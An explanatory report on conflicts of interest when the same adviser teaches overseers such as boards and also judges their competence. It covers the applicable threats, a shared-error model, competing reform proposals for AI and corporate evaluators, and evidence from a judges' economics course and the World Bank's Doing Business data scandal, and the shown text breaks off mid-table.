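# Conflicts of interest when the same consultants teach overseers and judge their competence

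## How one adviser comes to teach and judge the same overseer

Boards of directors supervise company managers, regulators supervise firms, and legislative committees supervise ministries. Each is an overseer, a person or body whose job is to supervise others. The company, laboratory or institution it supervises is the overseen party. Overseers usually know less about the work than the people who do it, so many turn to an outside adviser for courses, briefings and guidance. Shareholders, ministers or the overseers themselves may also want an outside opinion on whether the overseer does its job well. The adviser that taught the overseer knows both the subject and the overseer, so it is an obvious choice to give that opinion.

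An adviser that teaches an overseer and also judges the overseer's competence holds a dual role. Truck-driving instructors who also work as examiners hold a similar one. United States federal rules, as published by FindLaw, forbid these examiners to test applicants they trained themselves. The FMCSA's *Third Party Commercial Driver's License Testers* (2019), a proposal from the federal agency for truck and bus safety, would have let states lift the ban, because the agency believed that this could reduce testing delays.

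Education here means anything that shapes how an overseer understands its task, such as a course, a briefing on risk, or advice on which questions to ask managers. Evaluation means a judgement of the overseer's competence, against some standard, on which somebody will rely. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), the final draft of an international standard for bodies that certify people, defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. A board's intended result is good supervision, so a director who can recite the governance handbook but misses a shortfall in the accounts is not competent in this sense.

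Teachers routinely test their pupils without a conflict of interest, because a quiz that shows the teacher what to explain again is part of the teaching. The conflict starts when the pupil or someone else takes the mark as evidence of competence.

The definition of a conflict of interest that fits best comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. An evaluator's primary interest is an accurate verdict. The secondary interest is usually money, but the National Academies also list professional recognition and favours to students and colleagues, and a teacher is likely to have both of these interests. By this definition, the conflict exists whether or not anyone's judgement is affected,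 so pointing it out doesn't accuse anyone.

Examining an evaluator's motives or checking whether the verdict was right is not a reliable safeguard. According to the National Academies, outsiders can rarely establish motives, many of the people who depend on a professional decision cannot assess it, and those who can may only be able to do so after the damage is done. The collapse of Carillion, a large British government contractor, shows how late that can be. *Self or other* (Booth and Nordberg, 2020) recounts that the company's last annual report cited an evaluation by a leading specialist firm that had found the board "highly effective". Months later, in early 2018, the company went into liquidation. The paper does not suggest that the evaluators had taught the board or shaded their findings, but shareholders who read the report had no means of telling whether the verdict was sound.

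### One institute and its boards

The Institute of Directors in New Zealand, a membership organisation for people who sit on boards, offers boards both training and evaluation as part of its normal business. Its page *Find services for your board* lists five services: governance advice, help in appointing directors, board evaluation, guidance on directors' fees, and training. Here the institute is the adviser, the board is the overseer, and the managers who run the organisation are the overseen party.

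A board may begin with training, and the Institute of Directors' *In-house training* describes the steps. The institute discusses the board's goals, assesses how mature the organisation's governance is, drafts a programme with costs and dates, and sends a facilitator, usually for between half a day and a week. The content draws on the institute's own handbook, *The Four Pillars of Governance Best Practice*. At the end, the institute carries out an evaluation to make sure the board has achieved its goals. So even within a single training contract, the trainer assesses the board both before and after the course.

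If the board later wants a fuller review, it can use the Institute of Directors' *Board evaluations* service, which the institute describes as independent. The service uses a framework based on the same *Four Pillars*, so the institute would be measuring the board's governance against the handbook that the institute wrote and the board learned from.

The Institute of Directors' brochure *Find out where your board can lift its game* lists a basic evaluation for a commercial board at NZ$1,995. The directors answer 35 questions about their own board, and the institute's software turns the answers into a report. The top version costs NZ$10,995 and adds a governance expert who adapts the process to the board and leads a session on the results. The final report in every version contains an offer of membership, and three of the five versions come with a free copy of the *Four Pillars*. Membership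 lowers the price of the one-day course in the institute's *Governance Essentials* from NZ$1,295 to NZ$1,040.

None of this is evidence that the institute has ever biased a verdict, and some of it limits the opportunity to do so. In the automated versions, the directors provide the scores, and the institute influences the result through the questions, the recommendations and the benchmark. Some of the money that boards spend after an evaluation also goes to other advisers. *Good boards don't assume they have all the answers* (West, 2026), an article the institute published about one of its own customers, describes an evaluation of the board of Scouts Aotearoa. The chair, Michelle Urquhart, found the results reassuring and was surprised at how well the board was doing. The board then added a governance learning session to each of its meetings, but it went to its own lawyers for a detailed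 briefing on directors' obligations.

### Self-interest, self-review and familiarity

Accountants have thought about such conflicts for longer than most other professionals, because they check the books of the companies that pay them. The code of their international ethics board (IESBA, 2025) lists five threats to sound judgement. Two are advocacy, where an accountant promotes a client's position too far, and intimidation, where pressure deters an accountant from acting objectively. The other three account for most of the risk when the same adviser teaches and judges an overseer.

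A self-interest threat is the risk that an evaluator biases a judgement because money or future work depends on it. *Board Evaluations* (2024), by the governance consultancy Sodali, describes the suspicion that an outside firm hired to review a board might "go easy" on it if the firm has other services to sell, or might let the hope of further work influence its findings. Sodali advises particular care where the other services are worth more than the review. At the New Zealand institute's prices, four non-member directors taking the one-day course with the 10% group discount would pay NZ$4,662 in total, more than twice the price of the basic evaluation.

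The self-review threat is the risk that an evaluator will be lenient when judging its own designs, teaching or advice. The risk exists even if the evaluator has no prospect of another sale. If a board does badly a month after a course, the course may have been poor, but the person who taught it has a reason to prefer another explanation. IESBA extends the threat to work by anyone else in the same firm, so an adviser still faces it after sending one employee to teach and another to evaluate.

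The familiarity threat arises when a long or close relationship makes an evaluator too trusting. A trainer who has spent several days with a board, heard its problems in confidence and come to like its chair will find it harder to write that the chair is causing them. Sodali notes the same concern about reviewers who return to one board year after year, and adds that a board might benefit from a new reviewer even if the relationship has stayed healthy.

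One contract can create all three threats, and they need different remedies. A flat fee with no follow-on sales weakens the self-interest threat but doesn't affect the trainer's pride in the course. Changing the personnel addresses the threat from friendship, though the firm still has an interest in making sales.

The international standard for bodies that certify people treats training and certifying people within one organisation, or within related ones, as a threat to impartiality in itself. Under the 2012 edition, which ANSI (2012) reproduces, trainers could not examine their own trainees until two years after the training ended, although a certification body could shorten the interval if it showed that impartiality did not suffer. Such an interval is called a cooling-off period, a set time that must pass before someone who advised or worked for a party may judge it, or the reverse. The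 final draft of the new edition keeps the statement about impartiality but drops the two-year interval. It bars trainers from examining their own trainees unless the organisation can demonstrate how it controls the conflict. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), the published third edition, replaced the 2012 text in March 2026. The standard covers certificates for individuals, so an evaluation of a whole board normally falls outside it.

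### Why payment can push a grade down as well as up

An evaluator who also sells training can have a reason to grade an overseer harshly at first, as well as the incentive to flatter that people expect of a paid evaluator. A harsh first grade makes the training look necessary, and a generous second grade, given after the overseer has bought the training, makes it look effective.

Suppose a board's true competence is 65 out of 100 before a course and 70 after it, but the adviser reports 55 and then 80. The adviser can advertise a gain of 25 points, although the course raised competence by only 5. The adviser's two grades average 67.5, as do the true scores, so anyone who looked only at the averages might conclude that the adviser was unbiased. To detect the bias, one has to examine the grades from before and after the sale separately.

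The adviser need not plan any of this. A conscientious trainer looks for gaps to fill before a course and for signs of what it covered afterwards. IESBA warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports an existing belief, and here the trainer's belief about the overseer changes when the course ends. Many evaluation products have a milder form of the problem built into their design. Every board that buys the New Zealand institute's basic evaluation receives one recommendation for each of the survey's five sections, however well it scored. That may be good practice, since few boards have nothing to learn, but it also means that every report gives the customer something to work on.

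Whether the grade leans harsh or generous will depend partly on who will read it. Booth and Nordberg distinguish evaluations that aim to improve the board from those that seek legitimacy with outsiders. A chair who wants support for more training can accept a severe private report, and may even welcome it, while a board that intends to quote the result to shareholders wants a good one. In the institute's standard process, the board's administrator chooses who receives the report, and the chair normally sees it first. The evaluator may therefore not know, when writing the report, whether the board will use it to improve or to gain legitimacy with outsiders.

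### Shared error

All the threats so far involve an evaluator who could have given a more accurate verdict but did not. The dual role has another weakness, shared error, which remains even when the evaluator is honest, unpaid and a stranger to the overseer. A shared error is a mistaken belief that the evaluator and the party it judges both hold, so the evaluation cannot reveal it.

Suppose an adviser answers 100 yes/no questions about risk, such as whether the failure of one supplier would halt production or whether an insurance policy covers a cyberattack. The adviser gets 80 right and 20 wrong, but doesn't know which ones are wrong. If the overseer learns all 100 answers exactly as taught, it also learns the adviser's 20 mistakes.

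The adviser then tests the overseer, using the adviser's own answers as the marking key. Every answer matches, so the overseer scores 100%, although its true score is 80%. The test reveals none of the overseer's 20 errors, even though nobody cheated and the adviser marked each question as fairly as it could.

A second examiner who is no better than the adviser, also with 20 wrong answers, can still expose most of the overseer's errors if that examiner learned the subject elsewhere and makes mistakes independently. On average, this examiner will be wrong on one in five of the questions the overseer gets wrong, and on one in five of those the overseer gets right. Of the overseer's 20 errors, the examiner will therefore share about 4, and these go undetected because the only answers are yes and no, so two wrong answers always match. The examiner will answer the other 16 correctly and disagree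 with the overseer. The examiner will also disagree on 16 of the 80 questions the overseer gets right, this time by being wrong. That makes 32 disagreements, 16 of which expose errors by the overseer.

Independence is a matter of degree, though. Suppose the second examiner studied from much the same books as the adviser and shares 15 of its 20 errors with the adviser. It disagrees with the overseer on only 10 questions, 5 where the overseer is wrong and 5 where the examiner is, so it exposes 5 of the overseer's 20 errors. In general, an examiner with 20 errors, *s* of which the overseer shares, exposes 20 − *s* errors and disputes twice that many answers. The table adds a less accurate examiner for comparison.

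| Who marks the test | Examiner's own errors | Errors shared with the overseer | Score awarded | Answers in dispute | Overseer's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser | 20 | 20 | 100% | 0 | 0 of 20 |
| A second examiner with similar training | 20 | 15 | 90% | 10 | 5 of 20 |
| A second examiner with independent errors | 20 | 4 | 68% | 32 | 16 of 20 |
| A weaker examiner with independent errors | 30 | 6 | 62% | 38 | 14 of 20 |

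The weaker examiner gets 30 questions out of 100 wrong, but still exposes nearly three times as many of the overseer's mistakes as the better examiner, who learned from the same books as the overseer. How much an examiner's education differs from the overseer's can matter more for finding errors than how good that education is.

The independent examiner's score of 68% is also wrong, by 12 points. But the second test gives the overseer a list of 32 questions on which two informed parties disagree, and someone must then check who is right on each. An overseer that looks only at the headline score will prefer the adviser's 100%, or the 90% from the examiner with similar training, and be reassured by the agreement, though it is weak evidence that the answers are right. Two independent examiners who are each right 95% of the time would agree on about 90 questions in 100, but so would two who are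 each right 80% of the time and share 15 of their 20 errors, and nobody could tell which case applied from the score alone.

An overseer marked against the adviser's key also loses points for improving. If it corrects 5 of the 20 mistakes on its own, its true score rises to 85%, but its score on the adviser's test falls to 95%.

Many questions in real supervision have more than two possible answers. Two people who get such a question wrong independently will seldom give the same wrong answer, so more errors show up as disagreements than with yes/no questions. Errors from a common source can still go unnoticed. If the *Four Pillars* gave bad advice on some point, the institute would teach that advice, the directors would follow it, and the evaluation would count this as a strength. Using a different employee as examiner or requiring a two-year cooling-off period would not help. IESBA tells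 accountants to ask whether a reasonable and informed third party would probably reach the same conclusion. This is a good test of motive, but a third party who learned from the same handbook would reach the same conclusion too. Computer scientists face a similar problem when one language model writes another's training data and then grades that model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) is named after the bias they expect, in which the judge favours the model it helped train.

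### Advising the overseer one grades and advising the company one grades

Most research on advisers who also judge concerns those who advise and grade the company being overseen. An audit firm checks a company's accounts and also sells it non-audit services, such as tax work and consulting. A credit rating agency rates a company's bonds and also sells it advice. The overseers, who may be investors, regulators or the board, use these grades to supervise the company. In the dual role, the adviser instead grades the overseer.

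Advising a company's managers is easily confused with advising its board, because the company usually pays the consultant in both cases. A consultant can also do both at once. For example, a consultancy might design a company's risk controls for its managers, train the board to supervise those controls, and then report on whether the board is competent. If the board never questioned the controls, a low grade for the board would raise doubts about the consultancy's own design. AI safety evaluators can end up in either position, or in both.

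Research on auditors and rating agencies is still relevant to advisers who both teach and judge overseers, because they work in much the same position. Auditors and rating agency staff are professionals with reputations to protect, who earn money from the party they judge, sometimes review their own firm's work, and get to know their clients. If they grade customers who buy more leniently, there is reason to doubt that governance trainers are immune, and if they don't, that is some reassurance about the trainers.

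It is still only partial evidence. The sums may differ, since a few days of board training can bring in little compared with a consulting contract with a large company, although the National Academies cite research suggesting that even small gifts can sway decisions. The incentives also differ. A company that issues bonds hardly ever gains from a low rating, so research on ratings looks mainly for grades that are too high and would miss an adviser who marks a board down before the course. A board's grade is also harder to check. Bond ratings can be compared with defaults, and companies sometimes have to correct their published accounts, but an incompetent board can go for years without a crisis, and a good board can be unlucky.

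Shared errors are also hard to detect. Studies of how payment affects evaluators typically compare those who earn more from a client with those who earn less. If both groups learned from the same handbook, they miss the same errors, and the comparison shows no difference. A well-informed board has some chance of noticing when an auditor gets the company's accounts wrong. It is less likely to notice an adviser's mistake about what boards should look for, because it has learned the same mistake from the adviser.

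## The main views on combining the two roles

Most writers on evaluators that also give advice agree that the arrangement is risky, but they disagree about the remedy. Some would require separate firms for teaching and judging. Others would let one firm do both, with disclosure and other safeguards. Some think the mix of services matters less than who chooses and pays the evaluator, and some would license several private evaluators and let them compete. These positions can be called separation, safeguards, payer reform and licensed competition.

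There is little debate about consultants who both teach overseers and judge their competence, except among board reviewers, the outside firms that boards hire to assess how well the boards work. Most of the arguments therefore come from the debate about firms that both advise and grade the overseen company, and some apply better than others to consultants who teach and judge overseers.

The camps also overlap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the research institute AVERI, recommends separation, several safeguards and a search for new payers. One co-author, Dean Ball, has argued elsewhere for licensed competition, though the paper notes that authorship does not mean endorsing every claim.

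### Separate the roles by rule

The case for separating the two roles rests on the self-review threat, which affects even an honest teacher. A ban on combining them, like the American ban on driving examiners testing their own trainees, is also easy to apply, because regulators can check records of whether a firm taught a board last year without having to judge the firm's motives.

Reformers usually model their proposals on auditing, where the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted what American audit firms could sell to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to keep "strict boundaries between assurance work and non-assurance work", where assurance means checking something and giving an opinion that outsiders can rely on. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction, and they want audit firms to avoid depending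 on any single client for a material share of their revenue. Other professions often set this limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. They suggest that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

Bak-Coleman (2026), a harsher critic of today's AI evaluators, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that evaluators cannot establish their independence by declaring it, because the test is whether a reasonable outsider would believe it. Bak-Coleman traces how investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three, then asks how readers would feel about the same pattern in oil or tobacco. Bak-Coleman criticizes the structure and accuses nobody of bad faith, so an evaluator cannot answer the argument by pointing to good intentions.

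The sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), criticizes rules that cover only present ties. AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluators, covers only whether staff work for the company at the time of the evaluation, so it would miss a consulting job that ended a month earlier. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Two American heart associations let guideline panel members with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. Bak-Coleman proposes disclosure and recusal rather than a ban on everyone with a past tie.

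The heart associations' rule would suit the dual role well. The adviser who taught a board could tell the reviewer what the course covered and where the directors struggled, but the reviewer would judge their competence. This would give the reviewer much of the adviser's knowledge without having advisers assess directors they had taught.

Separating teaching from assessment protects less well against shared error, because consultants at two unconnected firms may have learned from the same handbook. To catch such errors, a rule would have to cover where examiners learned the subject, and none of these proposals does.

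### Combine the roles under safeguards

Sodali worries that reviewers might "go easy" on boards, but it opposes an outright ban on reviewers selling other services. A ban might stop a reviewer from doing follow-up work, such as a closer study of a weakness found in the first review. The board would then have to hire someone new, who would need time to learn what the reviewer already knew.

Sodali prefers limits on a reviewer's other services. It cites ecoDa, a European body for directors' associations, which recommends that companies adopt a policy for approving these services in advance, by type and by value. The policy could also list services that the reviewer may never provide. ecoDa's examples of potential conflicts include an executive search firm that evaluates a board's composition, since the firm could profit from finding that the board needs new members. When a company has a long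 relationship with a reviewer, Sodali recommends keeping the firm but changing its team, so that successive reviews remain comparable.

Pre-approval may work less well for board reviewers than for auditors. A board committee can refuse to let an auditor sell tax advice to a company's managers because the committee has authority over them. But when a board reviewer wants to sell training to the board, the people approving the purchase are usually the people under review. Pre-approval would have to come from someone with authority over the board, such as a shareholder or a regulator, and many boards have nobody in that position who would care about a training budget.

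The best argument for combining the roles is that assessors can help most while problems can still be fixed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says outside assessors can confirm a developer's own tests, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise the developer's staff lacks. It notes that reviews of test methods are most valuable early on, when the developer can still change the design. But a reviewer who points out a flaw at that stage is already giving advice. An assessor who was barred from advising would have to watch the developer run a bad test and criticise it afterwards. The same holds for a board reviewer who notices in the first week that the directors have misunderstood their duties.

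The Forum also argues that experts are scarce, because few people are both skilled at drawing out a model's full abilities and deeply knowledgeable about a field such as biosecurity. If only a few people can judge something well, a rule that excludes everyone who has advised on it may exclude the best judges. The Forum does not recommend that assessors grade their own designs, and it wants those who test by different methods to be independent of the developer's approach.

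Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells AI assurance, takes a similar view in *Schellman CEO*. If an evaluator helped design the controls it reviews, its objectivity "deserves scrutiny", a milder response than disqualification. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, document how they manage conflicts, use defined criteria and accept independent quality review. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, adds professional safeguards, including public registers of members, peer review, complaints procedures and published disciplinary outcomes. These give individual evaluators something to lose if they please a client dishonestly.

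Sodali and Schellman sell evaluations, and the Forum's members buy them, so all three have an interest in flexible rules. They are also the most likely to know what it costs to switch to a new evaluator. But neither Sodali nor the Forum offers figures showing that evaluators who have already advised a client judge it more accurately, and the case for safeguards depends heavily on that claim.

### Change who selects and pays the evaluator

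Reformers who want to change who pays evaluators see payment as a larger problem than mixed services, because an evaluator that sells only assessments still wants the client to come back. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, makes this objection to plans for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license to certify AI developers against safety standards. Under most of these plans, developers would choose and pay their own certifiers.

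An evaluator can have a strong incentive to judge favourably even if it sells no advice. Suppose it earns $100,000 a year for judging one client, which renews the contract with a probability of 90% after a favourable verdict and 50% after an unfavourable one. If this verdict and all later ones are favourable, the expected total of future fees, *V*, is 0.9 × ($100,000 + *V*), so *V* is $900,000. If this verdict is unfavourable and all later ones are favourable, the expected total is 0.5 × ($100,000 + $900,000), or $500,000. Honest criticism would therefore cost the evaluator an expected $400,000, four times the annual fee.

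If the evaluator also sells the client $50,000 of advice a year, on the same renewal terms, the cost of an unfavourable verdict rises to $600,000. A ban on the advice would bring it back down to $400,000. If a third party instead assigned evaluators without regard to past verdicts, but the client could still buy advice from them, the cost would fall from $600,000 to $200,000. In this case, changing who selects the evaluator reduces the cost by twice as much as separating the services.

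The result depends on the size of the advisory fees. If the advice were worth $1 million a year, it would make up $4 million of the $4.4 million total cost, and separation would remove most of the temptation. If a board bought the New Zealand institute's basic evaluation and a one-day course for four directors every year, training would make up about 70% of what an unfavourable verdict puts at risk. Payer reform therefore looks strongest where evaluation is the main business, as it is for many AI evaluators, and weaker where evaluation is a cheap way to win a training contract.

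Brundage and colleagues hold that an auditor's payment should never depend on the result, but that this is not enough, because the auditor may still believe that future work depends on a favourable finding. The risk is greater for small firms, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough that they could come to depend financially on the companies they evaluate.

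There is less agreement on who should pay instead. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, funds run by regulators, business customers in high-stakes sectors and levies on the whole industry, but recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. Brundage has also raised another option, reported in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), in which "auditees can pay but not select". Companies would still fund their audits but could no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract.

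The AI Frontiers essay favours mandatory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own capital. A separate post from the Institute for Law and AI explains why insurers might push for more safety than their customers would choose. For example, a fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, but the owner gains nothing from that protection and so spends too little on fire resistance. An insurer that covers most of the street pays fewer claims when any house becomes safer, so it has a reason to encourage owners to spend more.

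AI companies control evaluators' access to models, including unreleased ones, so an evaluator can lose the access it needs as well as money. According to MINT Research, AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but accepts credits for using the models of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Even if someone else paid evaluators, they would still depend on the companies' goodwill for access unless a law or contract guaranteed it.

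For a board, payer reform would mean that shareholders or a regulator chose the reviewer. The board could then no longer reward a favorable verdict by hiring the reviewer again. But the regulator might, in good faith, choose the firm that had taught the board, and that firm would still be reluctant to find fault with its own course.

### Rely on competition among licensed private judges

Supporters of licensed competition accept that private evaluators will want to please their customers, and try to make leniency unprofitable. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a system in which a government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve these outcomes. Companies must buy regulation from one of these regulators, but can choose which one and can switch. The government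 audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that such a system would regulate.

The private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency, while the licence fixes the quality of the outcome. Hadfield and Clark expect the market to attract money and engineers to inventing better methods of oversight, which they think governments do badly. The state would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of the thousand companies it might otherwise have to watch. Each regulator would also have a reason to expose a rival that won customers by cheating.

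*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adds a penalty for choosing a lenient judge. Developers would opt in to certification by a private body, and in return the law would protect them from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misuse their models. The government could revoke the licence of a body it found negligent, and every developer certified by that body would then lose the protection.

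A developer would therefore have to worry about a lax certifier's other customers. Suppose four developers use the same certifier, and each has an independent 5% chance a year of a disaster that exposes the certifier's negligence. The chance that at least one has such a disaster in a given year is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Each developer's risk of losing its protection is therefore almost four times what it would be if it were the only customer.

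The same feature could make the threat less credible. The more developers a certifier has, the more disruption a revocation would cause, and the harder companies would lobby against it. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and intends it for serious misconduct, so moderate leniency could go unpunished. Reputation might partly make up for this. Ball expects AI companies to need the trust of corporate customers, especially in regulated industries, and thinks a respected certificate could matter more to them than a fine.

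This camp worries less than the others about mixed services. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to build technology that shapes the decisions of the companies they regulate, and then to answer for the results. They also welcome engineers who leave AI companies to work for regulators, because these engineers bring knowledge. Bak-Coleman describes similar moves as a revolving door. Ball takes a middle position and suggests that the law could require certifiers' staff to sell their holdings in AI companies, keep recent industry employees off certifiers' boards and cap the share of staff with industry experience.

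In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) apply the argument to the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would create licensed IVOs. They point out that the public learned of several hacking incidents involving AI models only because the companies disclosed them. They believe the expertise for independent checks already exists, but no system yet requires and rewards the work. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes such laws. Ball was a fellow there when he published his framework.

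Advocates of licensed competition acknowledge that it could fail. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes as cases where governments failed to supervise the companies they relied on. They also say their model cannot create political will where a government has none. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* concedes that private governance quickly reached its limits wherever it operated on its own.

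The greatest difficulty for the dual role is measurement. A government can compare road regulators by counting accidents, but boards have no comparable measure of outcomes. Without one, the licence could not hold quality fixed, and evaluators might end up competing on leniency after all.

### The questions on which they part

Much of the disagreement depends on five factual questions. A clear answer to any of them would strengthen some positions and weaken others.

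**Does an adviser's teaching change what overseers decide?** If overseers make the same decisions after a course as before it, the adviser has little of its own work to review and has passed on few of its mistakes. The remaining danger would be the adviser's financial interest, which would favour changing who pays the adviser or adding safeguards. If decisions follow the teaching closely, so that overseers taught by different advisers decide similar cases differently, the case for a separately educated examiner is strong. The best evidence would come from overseers who did not choose their teacher, because a board that picks a cautious adviser may have been cautious already.

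To test whether selling advice makes an evaluator more lenient, a researcher could compare its verdicts on clients who buy advice with its verdicts on clients who don't. Both sets would need checking against later events, such as defaults or corrected accounts, because well-run clients may buy more advice and deserve their better grades. If verdicts were too lenient only for clients who bought advice, that would support separating the two roles. If they were too lenient whenever the client chose the evaluator, whether or not it bought advice, that would support changing who pays the evaluator. Accurate verdicts for both groups would suggest that reputation or existing safeguards were enough. Where the evaluator sells training, the study would also need to examine grades given before the sale separately, since these may be too harsh.

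The case for combining the roles under safeguards depends on whether advising makes the judge better informed. The best evidence for this would be that evaluators who have worked as advisers spot more real failures than outsiders given the same time and access, without raising more false alarms. Their extra knowledge would not be enough if they also kept quiet about more of what they found. Separating the roles could still be better if the knowledge is easy to hand over, because an outsider who read the adviser's notes and interviewed the adviser for a day might do as well without the conflict.

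**Do disclosure and internal separation work?** Disclosure can work by making evaluators more careful or readers more sceptical. Evidence that it does either, by about the right amount, would support safeguards. If evaluators stayed just as biased and readers trusted them just as much, disclosure would achieve little. Internal separation works if a firm's evaluation team judges clients of the firm's own trainers as strictly as an unconnected firm would. If the team is more lenient, separate firms should do the training and the evaluation, or someone other than the client should choose the evaluator.

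**Can a small market support separation?** Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised organisations testing frontier AI for safety had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. Suppose ten firms are able to judge a certain kind of overseer, but a firm may not judge an overseer it has advised within the cooling-off period. If each overseer has taken advice from three of the ten in that time, seven remain eligible, which is plenty. If only four firms are able to do the work, one remains, and it has no competitors to keep its price down.

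The case for separation would be stronger if new firms entered the market after a ban on combining the roles, while the case for safeguards would be stronger if the work shifted to less able evaluators. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it. Reformers who want to change who pays evaluators could use a levy to train more of them. A small market is also a problem for licensed competition, since Hadfield and Clark admit that two or three developers could hardly support several competing regulators.

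## What happened when one body taught or graded people in authority

Researchers and investigators have gathered some evidence on whether an adviser's teaching changes what overseers decide, and on whether grades become less reliable when the grader also coaches. The most careful study of teaching concerns American federal judges, who oversee regulators when companies challenge regulatory rulings in court.

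### Judges who took an economics course

From 1976 to 1998, the Law and Economics Center, a university research centre, ran a two-week economics course for federal judges. Business foundations and corporations provided much of the money, and the centre put the judges up at a beachside hotel. The organiser, Henry Manne, recalled asking eleven large companies for $10,000 each in letters that stressed antitrust law. Ten paid within a few weeks and the eleventh soon after. The centre did not grade the judges, so the course shows the effect of an interested party's teaching alone.

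*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) measured how judges' decisions changed after the course. Judges who choose to study economics may differ from those who don't, so the main analysis compares attenders only with judges who attended in other years. The centre admitted judges first come, first served, and from 1977 to the late 1980s it had more applicants than places, so late applicants had to wait for a later session. The year a judge attended therefore depended partly on luck. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so judges on the same court in the same year should hear similar cases.

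Suppose a judge voted against regulators in 40% of cases before the course and 60% afterwards, while judges on the same court who attended in other years went from 40% to 45%. The course's estimated effect would be the difference between those changes, 15 percentage points. Ash and colleagues made this kind of comparison across about 200,000 appeals court decisions from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences imposed by trial judges from 1992 onwards.

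After the course, appeals judges voted against federal labour and environmental agencies about 16 or 17 percentage points more often, and their opinions used more economic vocabulary. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, which fits the economic theory that harsher punishment deters crime. For drug crimes, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant. According to a former director of the course, Milton Friedman, one of the lecturers, always began by discussing the legalisation of recreational drugs. This match between the teaching and the later rulings is a reason to think the course caused at least part of the change.

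The course could have this effect without teaching anything false. It stayed within mainstream economics, and Manne invited liberal economists as well as conservative ones. But George Priest, who taught there regularly, recalled that the liberals had to speak on topics "far from familiar to them". The course also covered basic statistics, yet the judges' opinions contained no more statistical language afterwards, and possibly less. The judges seem to have adopted economic concepts more readily than the methods for testing them.

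The result on regulators is less certain than its size suggests. In most versions of the analysis, judges were already turning against the agencies in the three years before they attended. When the analysis allows each judge a separate trend over time, this earlier trend disappears and the effect of the course remains. Even so, Ash and colleagues cannot rule out that some judges signed up because their views were already changing. The effect also does not hold when the analysis gives more weight to courts and years with more cases. The comparison measures mainly short-run effects, because the colleagues used for comparison eventually take the course too, and it cannot show how judges who never attended would have responded.

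The evidence is weakest on antitrust, the subject Manne had stressed to the companies. An earlier draft by Ash and colleagues reported more lenient antitrust rulings, but the main antitrust analysis in the later version has only about 100 cases, and most of its estimates are too imprecise to support a conclusion. So the study is good evidence that the course changed rulings, but weak evidence that the companies got what they had paid for.

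It is also unclear whether the judges became more competent. Ash and colleagues cite work by Baye and Wright, who found that litigants were less likely to appeal the antitrust decisions of judges with this kind of training. Better reasoning could explain that. But by the late 1990s about half of appeals court cases had at least one graduate of the course on the panel, and a losing party has less reason to appeal to judges who learned the same economics. If the course taught a mistake, graduates on both courts would share it, and the low rate of appeals would look like evidence of competence. Later judges did not cite graduates' opinions more often than before.

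The effect may not be limited to judges. Ash and colleagues also mention a study by Azgad-Tromer and Talley, in which utility regulators who took a finance course then set prices closer to what standard finance theory recommends. If a consultant's lessons change a board's decisions in the same way, a consultant who later evaluates the board will largely be judging their own advice.

### The World Bank ranked governments and sold them advice

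The World Bank both taught and graded governments, which supervise companies. Its annual *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 countries by how easy their rules made it for small and medium-sized companies to do business. The Bank also sold governments advice on improving those rules, under contracts it called Reimbursable Advisory Services.

Politicians campaigned on the rankings. The Bank itself used the report to justify, design or monitor projects worth $15.5 billion in loans, according to *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), a review by outside economists. In 2020, members of the team that produced the report told their managers that some of the data were false. For the World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), auditors interviewed 15 of the team's staff. Nine said they had been pressured to manipulate data, and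 eight of those said they had done so.

The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who had ordered the changes and why. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) describe changes to four countries' data in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. They collected about five million documents, reviewed the 80,000 most likely to matter and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

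| Country and edition | What staff changed | Effect | Likely reason | Link to paid advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | Three data points, on starting a business, credit and taxes | Ranked 78th instead of 85th | The Bank wanted China's support in raising capital | Advisory projects followed the report |
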